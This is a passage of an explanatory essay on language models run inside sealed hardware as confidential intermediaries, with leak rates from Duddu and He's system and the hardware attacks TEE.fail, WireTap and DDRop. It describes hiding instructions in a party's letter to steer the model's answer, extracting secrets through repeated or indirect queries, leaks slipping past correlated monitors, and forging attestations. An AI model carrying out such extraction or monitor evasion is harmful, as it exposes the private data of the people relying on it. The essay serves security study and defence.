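The input constraint stops a millionaire from typing instructions to the model where a number belongs. Ordinary code enforces the output constraint by blocking any reply except the two permitted words, so the constraint works even if the model misbehaves and starts to write out the other person's fortune. The model can still give the wrong answer, but a single answer cannot reveal more than one bit.

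The proposal is meant for tasks less precisely defined than comparing two numbers, which doesn't require a language model. Two research groups could each submit a list of unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could have a model read a company's code and database and learn only whether the company stores customers' data insecurely. A landlord could learn whether a tenant had badly damaged the premises without watching the camera recordings.

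### What the environment has to guarantee

The first requirement is statelessness, meaning that the model must not learn from the data or keep any of it. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power between sessions to wipe its memory. The practical substitute is a trusted execution environment (TEE). In early 2025 the researchers considered this imperfect because Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee statelessness by themselves, and operators might have to switch them off and on again.

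Apple had already adopted the same principle for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too complex for a user's device. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists "stateless computation" among the service's core requirements. Apple is extending the service to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. It says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, and it promises to publish the software for inspection. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an outside review of the design and selected components of Google's similar service, Private AI Compute. Both services protect a user from the operator, but neither has to keep one user's secret from another user who receives an answer based on it.

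In bargaining, an intermediary that erases everything cannot detect that the seller has already tested nine prices, and about ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the buyer's limit. Repeated questions can also weaken the protection that random noise provides. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studies firms that disguise their unit costs and profit margins before asking a language model about them. An attacker could recover more of the numbers as questions accumulated if the firm drew a new random disguise for each one, but recovery stayed near the level for a single question if the firm kept the same disguise throughout. An intermediary that has erased the first session cannot reuse its noise. The software around the model therefore has to keep some record, such as how often these two parties have asked, even if the model retains nothing.

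Shumailov and colleagues also require information-flow control, which means fixing in advance the path data takes through the system. In the machine sale, each side's letter could go only to the model, and the model's reply only to a filter. They suggest running the filter in a separate TEE and defining the permitted outputs with a formal grammar, so that a short program can check them.

Finally, the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are the ones in use. In practice, today's TEEs limit them to models with public weights, which the other side can also download and attack in private beforehand. If part of the software has to stay secret, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read it inside the TEE and report whether it violates the user's conditions. They call this a "soft guarantee" because the public model could miss a violation.

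### What the parties give up compared with cryptography

Suppose two companies want to know how many age groups they both target. Each writes a list such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a 1 for each group it targets and a 0 for each group it doesn't. A garbled circuit needs one gate for each pair of digits and a few more to add up the matches. For a task this small, cryptography probably takes less computation than a language model, and it gives a stronger guarantee. As the companies add finer age groups and other attributes, the circuit grows, while the computation the model needs changes much less.

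For research plans written in prose, no practical circuit exists, and running the model itself under encryption is still far too slow. The parties then have to accept a weaker assurance, because a model environment protects their secrets only as long as the hardware, the filter and the model work as expected, whereas a cryptographic protocol relies on certain mathematical problems remaining hard. Shumailov and colleagues think part of this weakness is permanent. Nobody can state exactly when two research plans are "in competition", so nobody can prove that a model has decided it correctly.

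### A test of competence from 2025

An intermediary also has to get the answer right. Shumailov and colleagues tested this with graph colouring, a puzzle in which each point in a network gets one of three colours and linked points must have different colours. Cryptographers use it as a standard example for zero-knowledge proofs, because one person may want to prove to another that she has a valid colouring without showing it. With a shared model, she could submit the colouring and the other person would learn only whether it is valid.

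They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive model of the time, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. It was right 35 per cent of the time overall. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the colourings were valid, so a program that approved every colouring would have been right about 73 per cent of the time.

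The conditions were unfavourable because the model had to answer immediately in one word and could not write code. The prompt also specified colours numbered 1 to 3, but its example used 0 to 2. If the test colourings also used 0, a model that applied the instruction literally would have rejected valid ones.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, soon did far better. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), Heyman and Zylberberg set the harder task of finding a colouring, though on smaller networks of up to eight points. Four conventional models had error rates above 60 per cent on the difficult problem types, while the early reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had rates above 15 and above 10 per cent respectively. Three months later, the same researchers reported in *Reasoning Large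 Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) that o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, at their highest effort settings, made no errors in 2,500 attempts each at eight-point problems. When the problems were reworded to be about friends choosing shirts, the two models made two and five errors respectively.

Many of the errors that remained across the six models tested came from links the models had invented. Such errors are a concern for an intermediary because someone who receives only "no" cannot see that the model misread a document.

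Later tests show further progress. In *GTBench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.8 per cent on undergraduate questions about networks and 82 per cent on graduate-level proofs. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the input still matters. On one task with sparse networks, accuracy ranged from 60.5 to 89.1 per cent depending on how the network was written. Tables of ones and zeros worked best for dense networks, and ordinary sentences worked best for sparse ones. The 2025 test used tables for sparse networks, which may have lowered the score further.

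Shumailov and colleagues noticed that Gemini wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself. Later work supports having the model write a program and a computer run it. Xu and colleagues cite a method that does this with 92.7 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on five sets of network problems.

### The first implementation

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind and published it in September 2026. It runs on an Intel server with an Nvidia H100, both in confidential mode, and handles three tasks. In the first, a party asks questions about another party's document without learning certain marked items in it. In the second, several parties learn which categories their private collections have in common. For instance, two parties with lists of suspicious bank accounts might learn that both lists include shell companies.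 In the third, the system answers questions using a private database.

The model is the first line of defence. Duddu and He retrained it to withhold marked items even when someone tampers with its internal state. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. During training, an automated adversary shifts these numbers slightly in whatever direction makes the model most likely to reveal the secret, and the training then adjusts the model to resist. In simplified form, training minimises

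average of [ max over small shifts δ of −log(1 − P(secret appears, given δ)) ] + β × (change from the original model)

The first term is 2.3 if the worst shift gives the secret a 90 per cent chance of appearing, and 0.01 if it gives a 1 per cent chance. The second term keeps the model from becoming useless, for example by refusing every question. Because the method trains the model against shifted activations rather than particular wordings, it may also work against requests that nobody has tried before.

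A retrained model may still describe a secret without stating it, so a second model, the monitor, checks each answer for leaks. If it finds one, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without the protected item or any description of it. The monitor and paraphraser are both copies of Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different company than the three models that answer the questions.

Duddu and He also close a timing channel. A language model takes longer to generate a longer answer, so its response time could reveal how many categories two lists have in common. Their system makes the model generate the same number of tokens for every answer and removes the padding before release.

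### Signing each answer

Ordinary remote attestation identifies the program that the hardware has loaded. Duddu and He add a signature for each answer:

signature = Sign(secret key; Hash(prompt, signed inputs, signed model, output), nonce)

The "signed inputs" are hashes of what each party submitted, and the "signed model" is a hash of the weights. In a negotiation, the buyer could use these to check that the agreed model produced the proposal she received, and that the operator had not changed her 900 to 950 before it reached the model. Further signatures cover the monitor's verdict and the paraphraser's rewrite, but none of the signatures shows that the agreed model is fair.

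A plain hash would not hide a price, though. If the seller received the hash of the buyer's limit and knew the limit was a whole number up to 1,000, he could hash every possibility and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string, called a salt, to the input before hashing. Duddu and He mention salts for the combined signatures they use when many parties ask at once, but their formula for signing a single party's input doesn't include one.

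### How much leaked

They tested Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Automated attacks generated the "adversarial" queries in the table, while the "indirect" queries ask the model to describe a secret or spell it out. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that disclosed a marked item, word for word or paraphrased, as a range across the three models.

| Task | Queries | Unprotected | After retraining | With monitor and paraphraser too |
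|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Adversarial | 59–100 | 12–21 | 1–3 |
| Questions about a document | Indirect | 49–66 | 19–34 | 2–5 |
| Shared categories | Adversarial | 49–100 | 9–13 | 2–4 |
| Shared categories | Indirect | 15–64 | 10–14 | 3–4 |
| Database | Adversarial | 80–100 | 4–23 | 0–3 |
| Database | Indirect | 67–100 | 13–89 | 1–5 |

If only literal disclosures count, the full system leaked in 0 to 4 per cent of its answers to adversarial queries. The monitor and paraphraser were essential. On the database task, retraining raised gemma's leakage under indirect queries from 67 to 89 per cent, and the monitor and paraphraser then cut it to 5 per cent. Even honest questions produced a leak in up to 4 per cent of cases.

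The protection reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. Duddu and He scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the full system scored at most 3.3 points lower than the unprotected model. The exception was gemma on shared categories, where the score fell from 78 to 64. On general tests of knowledge and common sense, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

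The protections slowed the model's answers. An unprotected model answered a question about a document in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. The monitor added 8.6 seconds to every answer, and the paraphraser added another 29.4 seconds when the monitor found a leak. The signatures added less than 0.2 per cent.

These delays seem to create a new timing channel, because the fixed length applies to the model that answers, while the paraphraser runs only when needed. A seller who waits 40 seconds instead of 11 can guess that his question touched something protected. The system could delay every answer to 41 seconds, which would be acceptable for a contract proposal but tedious in a conversation.

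### Why the results may not carry over to bargaining

Duddu and He used software to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers as sensitive in advance. The training and the monitor protect only marked items, and the leak rates cover only those, so the true rates could be higher. A reservation value belongs to none of these categories. The buyer could mark "900" herself, but she would also have to think to mark the remark about her equipment budget, because the seller could work out the number from it.

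They also removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a sensitive item. This was reasonable for measuring accuracy and secrecy separately, but it excludes the central conflict in a negotiation. Under the midpoint rule, the correct price itself reveals the buyer's limit, and a monitor cannot prevent that without changing the price. None of the three tasks involved bargaining or required the model to use a secret in this way.

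The attacks were moderately strong. The attacker knew which items to look for, and in one test it optimised its queries against the monitor as well as the model. Duddu and He report that these queries were ineffective after retraining. However, one of their two main attacks tried at most five strategies from a fixed list, whereas some of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested failed only after hundreds of rounds. A leak rate of 3 per cent is also high if an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

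The measurement of indirect leaks also has a weakness, because separate copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, served as the monitor and as the judge of whether released answers still contained a leak. If the model cannot detect some kind of hint, the monitor lets it through and the judge counts the answer as safe. On the shared-categories task, the rate of literal leaks and the rate that includes indirect ones are identical in every condition, even for unprotected models that had been asked to disclose information indirectly. Perhaps those models never hinted at anything without also stating it, but the judge may have missed the hints.

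Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. They apply it to false claims that both models accept, but it holds equally for leaks that both overlook. If the monitor misses a share p₁ of leaks, the judge misses p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

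If each copy misses 10 per cent of leaks and their errors are independent, both miss the same leak 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 3.7 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 10 per cent if they make exactly the same errors. Duddu and He gave the two copies different instructions, so the copies probably did not make exactly the same errors, but nobody has measured the correlation.

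A judge from another company might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and in another comparison it rose slightly. A more convincing test would be to have people read a sample of the released answers and try to guess the secrets.

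Some of the other limits are easier to fix. Duddu and He chose small models so that the answering model, the monitor and the paraphraser would fit on one chip, but other researchers have used the same kind of training on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Duddu and He did not test hardware side channels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the cloud provider must also secure the machines against physical attacks.

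### One word or a whole proposal

A strict output constraint avoids most of these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising a leak. The most that one answer can reveal depends on the number of permitted answers:

maximum leakage in bits = log₂(number of permitted outputs)

An answer of "first" or "second" can carry 1 bit, and a whole number from 1 to 10 can carry about 3.3 bits. The buyer's limit takes about 10 bits if it is a whole number up to 1,000. A 300-token reply from a model that chooses among 150,000 possible tokens can carry more than 5,000 bits, so it could contain the limit hundreds of times in forms that no monitor would recognise.

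The constraint limits how much information gets out, but not which information. If the inputs are free text, the seller could hide an instruction in his letter that makes the model answer "yes" whenever the buyer's limit is above 850. The output would still be one permitted word, but the seller would learn something the two sides had not agreed to reveal. Repeated questions make this worse. According to *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), even if individual answers are blocked, someone can reconstruct forbidden knowledge from several permitted answers, and any defence that prevents this inevitably makes the system less useful to honest users.

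One-word answers often help little, however. Two research groups that learn they are competing still don't know on which project, and to find out they have to talk, which may reveal each group's plans. Recipients also cannot check a "yes", because the reasons for it are in material they are not allowed to read. The agents in the Stanford experiment improved people's contracts by proposing closing dates and transfer arrangements, which a yes-or-no intermediary could not have done.

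*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a limit on leakage can reduce usefulness. In the system it tested, a small model on the user's own device reads the private data and steers the answer of a larger model in the cloud, which receives only the question with the private parts removed. The system keeps a running total of how far the private data shifted the choice of each token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When the total reaches a set limit, the private data stops influencing the answer.

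They tested this on school mathematics problems, hiding the numbers from the cloud model. The smallest local model solved 41 per cent alone and 83 per cent with the cloud model's help and no limit on leakage. Sending the whole problem to the cloud gave 92 per cent. A budget of 64 nats preserved about two thirds of the gain, but with 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers. Identifying a buyer's limit between 0 and 1,000 takes only about 6.9 nats, so a budget too small for solving these problems could still reveal that limit exactly. Budgets also add up, so ten answers at 1 nat each allow as much leakage as one answer at 10.

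Much of the leakage counted in these tests came from step-by-step solutions that repeated the private numbers. In another method, tested on the same problems, the cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers, and the user's device ran it on them. This revealed nothing and did fairly well, scoring 69 per cent. An intermediary inside sealed hardware can also reason at length in private and release only its conclusion.

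Google's Recorder app already uses a model with restricted outputs to produce statistics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a Gemma model in a TEE sorts users' transcripts into topics. Only the total for each topic leaves the TEE, after the system has added random noise. No individual can affect the totals much, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever question the developer gives the model, even one designed to single out a particular user. This approach would not work for two negotiators, because a proposal that hardly depended on either of them would be useless to both.

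For the machine sale, a form could serve as a compromise between one word and free text. A conventional program would calculate the price, and the model would read both sides' letters and fill in the rest from fixed lists:

- delivery on one of five days
- one of four warranties
- transport at the buyer's or the seller's expense.

This allows 40 combinations, or about 5.3 bits. If the seller took control of the model and used the form to encode the buyer's limit, he could narrow the limit to a range of about 25. That is a serious leak, but he would have to give up any say over delivery, warranty and transport, and the buyer could still refuse the strange contract that resulted. If the model never received the limit, the form could reveal only what her letter implied about it. The form also restricts an honest model to terms that the two sides thought to list. If the buyer wants to trade in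 her old machine and the form has no box for a trade-in, the model cannot propose one.

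## Attacks on the hardware: TEE.fail and forged attestations

A form with 40 combinations limits what the seller can learn from an answer, but only the sealed hardware stops the operator from reading the machine's memory. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an operator could defeat that hardware. They recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

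The equipment is a device fitted to the server's memory that lets an attacker watch encrypted data travelling to and from the processor. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using a hobbyist's skills. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

On fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating, the researchers recovered the key that underpins a machine's attestations. With the key, they could sign an attestation for any program, or for no real program, on any computer.

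They ran an unprotected language model chat service and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. They did not need to break Nvidia's graphics chips to do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode depends on a TEE in the server's main processor. A breach of that TEE therefore undermines the graphics chip's protection too.

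On AMD's newest server chips, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from a program running inside the TEE. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but not from a device attached to the hardware.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

These attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. Until the key changes, the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext, the scrambled version an outsider sees. Suppose the intermediary records "deal" or "no deal" at one fixed place after each negotiation. The operator cannot decrypt either, but he sees the same two ciphertexts recur. If he takes part in one negotiation and it ends in a deal, he learns which ciphertext means "deal" and can infer that the other means "no deal".

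Extracting a long secret takes more work than extracting a yes-or-no answer, but Chuang and colleagues recovered the Intel key by observing the processor produce a single signature.

The remedy is to encrypt data differently each time the processor writes it to memory. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did this, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped the feature when it extended protection to about a terabyte on servers. A language model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it would not have fit in the memory that the older design protected.

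Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in chips it has already made. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a fix in new hardware unrealistic for now.

### What a forged attestation does to a negotiation

The buyer's computer checks the signature, the nonce and the hash of the program before it sends her limit of 900. A seller with a recovered key can pass all three checks. He takes the nonce her computer sent, adds the hash of the program they agreed on, and signs both, while his own computer runs a different program. Her encrypted connection then ends on his computer, and he reads her limit.

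The forgery therefore breaks the secrecy and the buyer's only way of checking it. The seller can also make his program output any price he likes, so she can no longer trust it to be neutral. The signatures that Duddu and He add to each answer would not help her, because the attestation is her only reason to trust the signing key.

The seller can buy one suitable server, recover its key in private, and invite the buyer to connect to a computer in his office, so he doesn't need access to a machine in somebody else's building. Whoever houses the machine is the most likely attacker, because that person has access and, if he is one of the negotiators, a motive. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware, preferably a cloud provider with no reason to attack either side.

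An attack of this kind may also go undetected. Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, and concluded that a dishonest operator could steal its secrets and trade on them without being caught. In the NDAI model, the maximum value of a secret that the hardware can safely protect falls to zero if nobody can detect a breach.

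### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that several of the same researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. Another team had published a similar attack, Battering RAM, at about the same time as WireTap. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation server chips, which use an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory of newer servers.

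WireTap also reads encrypted traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap recovered a signing key in less than 45 minutes, compared with about 15 for TEE.fail. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join a test network run by Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and received the network's master secret. Battering RAM observes memory and also interferes with it by making two addresses lead to the same stored data.

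### Outside the threat model

On 28 October 2025, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type were outside its threat model, the list of attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to the technology site Wombatech (2025). Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's model as covering someone tapping the encrypted connection between the processor and the graphics chip, but not someone opening the chip itself.

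The exclusion makes sense for a company that rents a server in a large data centre and worries about the provider's software or other customers, but much less when the aim is to avoid trusting the operator at all. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects had used TEEs for that purpose and let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. Two negotiators who put a TEE in the seller's office would make the same mistake.

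### New attacks in 2026

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (September 2026) presents a small device for DDR5 servers that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The researchers used this to forge attestations on Intel servers. The device runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier equipment for DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The attacker needs control of the server's software as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

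Other new attacks need no device, which puts them inside the chipmakers' own threat models. All three of the following affect AMD's TEE:

- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how an operator's software could read and change protected memory or forge attestations.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from the first generation of chips with this TEE. With it, an operator can make an attestation claim any version of AMD's security software, however out of date the real one is.
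- *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected programs through traces they leave in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action seemed necessary because their attack depended on a flaw the company had already disclosed. Disclosure does little to protect a buyer who sends her limit to one of these chips, since part of the flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. Her software can at least refuse attestations from that generation of chips.

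Newer hardware still has the underlying weakness. An April technical paper from Intel (2026) still described deterministic memory encryption. Some chips can add a check value to each small block of memory to expose tampering, but the value contains no counter or date, so an old block with its old value should still pass. Intel plans to drop SGX, the older of its two TEEs, after its Diamond Rapids server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX, the one it is keeping, is also vulnerable to TEE.fail and DDRop.

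### Can guards solve the problem?

Physical attacks are practical only for somebody who can reach the server. The Ritual employee's post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An intruder would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and get the results out, and several people would probably notice. A seller who wants to know the most a buyer would pay for a used machine will not attempt this.

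Guards don't protect against the provider itself or against a government that can give it orders. According to the post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell its customer. The post speculates that officials could also demand signing keys from the chipmakers. A state that negotiates through a machine in another country would have to take this possibility seriously.

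TEEs still make such demands harder to meet. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who wrote that the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A provider that stores the 900 in an ordinary database can look it up in seconds. If the number is in a TEE, the provider has to attack its own hardware or software to get it, and the staff who carry out the attack could become whistleblowers.

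Using several providers makes a wrong result easier to detect, but it doesn't protect the secrets. Suppose three providers each run the midpoint program on the same two limits. If one announces 700 and the others 600, the buyer and seller know something is wrong. But all three machines hold the buyer's limit of 900, and a breach of any one reveals it. Secure multiparty computation would avoid this for a price comparison, though not yet for a conversation with a language model.

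How long a secret is exposed also matters. In *πCreds*, a design by Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), a language model inside a TEE reads private records, such as a purchase history, and certifies a fact about their owner. *πCreds* assumes that the machine is in a reputable cloud provider's data centre and that most software attacks would take longer than the data spends in the machine. However, a false certificate stays valid after the session ends. Similarly, in a negotiation, the buyer's limit might be in memory for only a few minutes, but a rigged price would bind her once she had signed.

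### Proving where the machine is

The buyer also has to know that the machine is in a guarded building, which ordinary attestation does not show. The Ritual employee points out in the post that Google publishes the startup software for its confidential servers. The employee could run that software on a server in a basement and get an Intel attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

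Sakurai proposes a simple addition. Every TEE chip has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the certificate that the chipmaker issues for it. The check would work as follows:

1. The cloud provider signs a certificate for each chip that it keeps in its data centres.
2. The buyer's computer checks the attestation in the usual way and reads the chip's identifier.
3. It sends the 900 only if the provider has signed a certificate for that identifier.

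A seller who has recovered a key from his own server fails the third step, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. When the provider sells a server, it has to cancel the chip's certificate, or the next owner could pass off a machine at home as part of the data centre. The scheme also does not protect against people with access to the provider's own machines.

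Others have similar proposals. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its Intel-based machines, and AMD has a version for cloud providers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) extends the TEE with a proof of its location, and *Mind the Gap* describes the approach as combining two roots of trust, the chipmaker and the data centre's operator. A related alliance keeps a shared register of machines, whose members witness each machine's location in person and vote on whether to add it. This takes longer but doesn't require trusting a single company.

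According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response to TEE.fail either already limited who could run its machines or began to do so. With such a check, two negotiators would have to trust a named company's guards and staff instead of an unknown host. They could also inspect a machine together before the talks start, as rival states have done with arms-control equipment.

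### Public logs and outside inspection

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp, add a different kind of safeguard. Each company records a hash of every version of its server software in a public log, where old entries cannot be changed or removed. A user's phone sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry. The company therefore cannot give one user a doctored version without leaving public evidence, and outside researchers can inspect the logged software.

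The log helps users decide which programs to accept, but it cannot show whether an attestation is genuine, because a forger would use the hash of an approved program. Both services therefore also pass requests through an outside company that hides who sent them, so an attacker who has broken into one server cannot choose whose requests arrive there. This works well with millions of users, but not for two negotiators who have agreed to use a particular machine, because there are no other users to hide them among.

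SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also found a weakness in how phones and other clients connect to attested servers. A client could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's Private Processing, among other systems. Sakurai argues that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack, so checking who holds the machine would address this problem too.

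### The cost in speed

Models run at nearly full speed on sealed hardware, which is a large advantage over encrypted computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the effect on speed in June 2026 by running the same models on the same server, which had eight Nvidia B200 chips, with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai.

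| Task | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering on one chip, with well-configured software | Under 1 per cent |
| Answering on four chips, with a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5 per cent |
| Answering on eight chips, with the same model | About 3 per cent |
| Answering with poorly configured software, or writing short replies to long inputs | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10 to 13 per cent |

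Confidential mode causes delay by encrypting the graphics chip's communication with the processor and with other graphics chips. Calculations inside the chip take no longer than usual. Each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, so sending many at once reduces the delay. In a simulation of a model writing text, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent 181 separate instructions, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one package.

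Reading two long letters and answering with one word is a task that can fall in the 30 to 40 per cent row. Even that loss is trivial next to that of homomorphic encryption, which made one of Cerium's chips about 12,000 times slower. Asad and Grunseid measured only how much performance the protection takes away and did not test whether it works.

### Learning from the timing

An attacker can sometimes learn about a negotiation without reading any of its data. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing side channel between two customers who rent separate graphics chips in the same server. Both chips use the server's main memory, so when one customer's model is busy, the other customer's memory reads take slightly longer. The length of the slowdown shows how long the model was writing.

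The attacker's estimates ranked replies by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The attacker could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, if its refusals were shorter than its other replies. If the seller rented the chip next to the intermediary's, he could tell whether the buyer had received a refusal to discuss her budget or a contract proposal, because the refusal would probably be short and the proposal long. Encrypting the memory might not prevent this, because the seller times only his own reads.

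The attack works only if the model keeps sending data to main memory, for instance because it doesn't fit on its graphics chip. A commercial-grade set-up that sent data in short bursts did not leak measurably, and the full attack failed on about a third of new runs. The attack is also easier to prevent than TEE.fail. A provider can place customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory, and doing so nearly eliminated the signal. If the intermediary always generated the same number of tokens, as Duddu and He's model does, the seller would have no differences in length to measure.

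## Arms-control information barriers: how adversaries checked one machine

Two negotiators who don't want to rely on a cloud provider could check the hardware together before either enters a secret. Arms-control researchers have worked on this kind of joint check since the late 1980s. Suppose a treaty requires one state to dismantle nuclear warheads and lets another state's inspectors confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. A radiation measurement could help, but the full data would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the warhead's nuclear material, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

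The proposed solution is an information barrier, a system that analyses the detector's data and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Only the host has a secret here. In the machine sale, the buyer and the seller each have a limit to hide and a result to check, so each would be both host and inspector.

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the problem by concentrating on missiles and bombers instead of warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. Researchers' knowledge of information barriers therefore comes from prototypes and exercises.

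### Certification and authentication

The host has to be sure that the barrier does not store or transmit anything classified, a check that arms-control specialists call certification. The inspectors have to be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host cannot turn it green with a hidden switch, a check called authentication. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser says that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

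Either check is fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder because, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, both sides want the last private inspection. Inspectors left alone with the barrier could add a transmitter, and the host could add a switch. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification a prime opportunity for the host to tamper, because the host may carry it out with no inspector present.

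MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a procedure that gives neither side the last word:

1. Both sides design the barrier together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies in private and certifies them.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the visit and at least one more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals.
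4. The inspectors' laboratory tests the copy they took home in any way it likes.
5. Both sides test the copy for the visit together.
6. They use it on the warhead.

The host cannot know which copy the inspectors will choose. If it rigs one copy out of ten, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it, and if it rigs all ten, any copy they examine in their laboratory could reveal the tampering.

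Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply n copies. The host tests all but two of them to destruction, and both sides use the remaining two interchangeably. The chance of a malicious substitution going unnoticed is then

p = 2/(n(n − 1))

With ten copies, the formula gives a 1 in 45 chance that two rigged copies are the two that survive. But a single rigged copy would survive 1 time in 5, and one might be enough to steal a secret.

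Random selection also requires each side to guard the copies between steps. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this could become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details are not well understood. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

### The UK-Norway barrier

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first such project to pair a state that has nuclear weapons with one that does not. Because the two countries are allies, they had to pretend to distrust each other.

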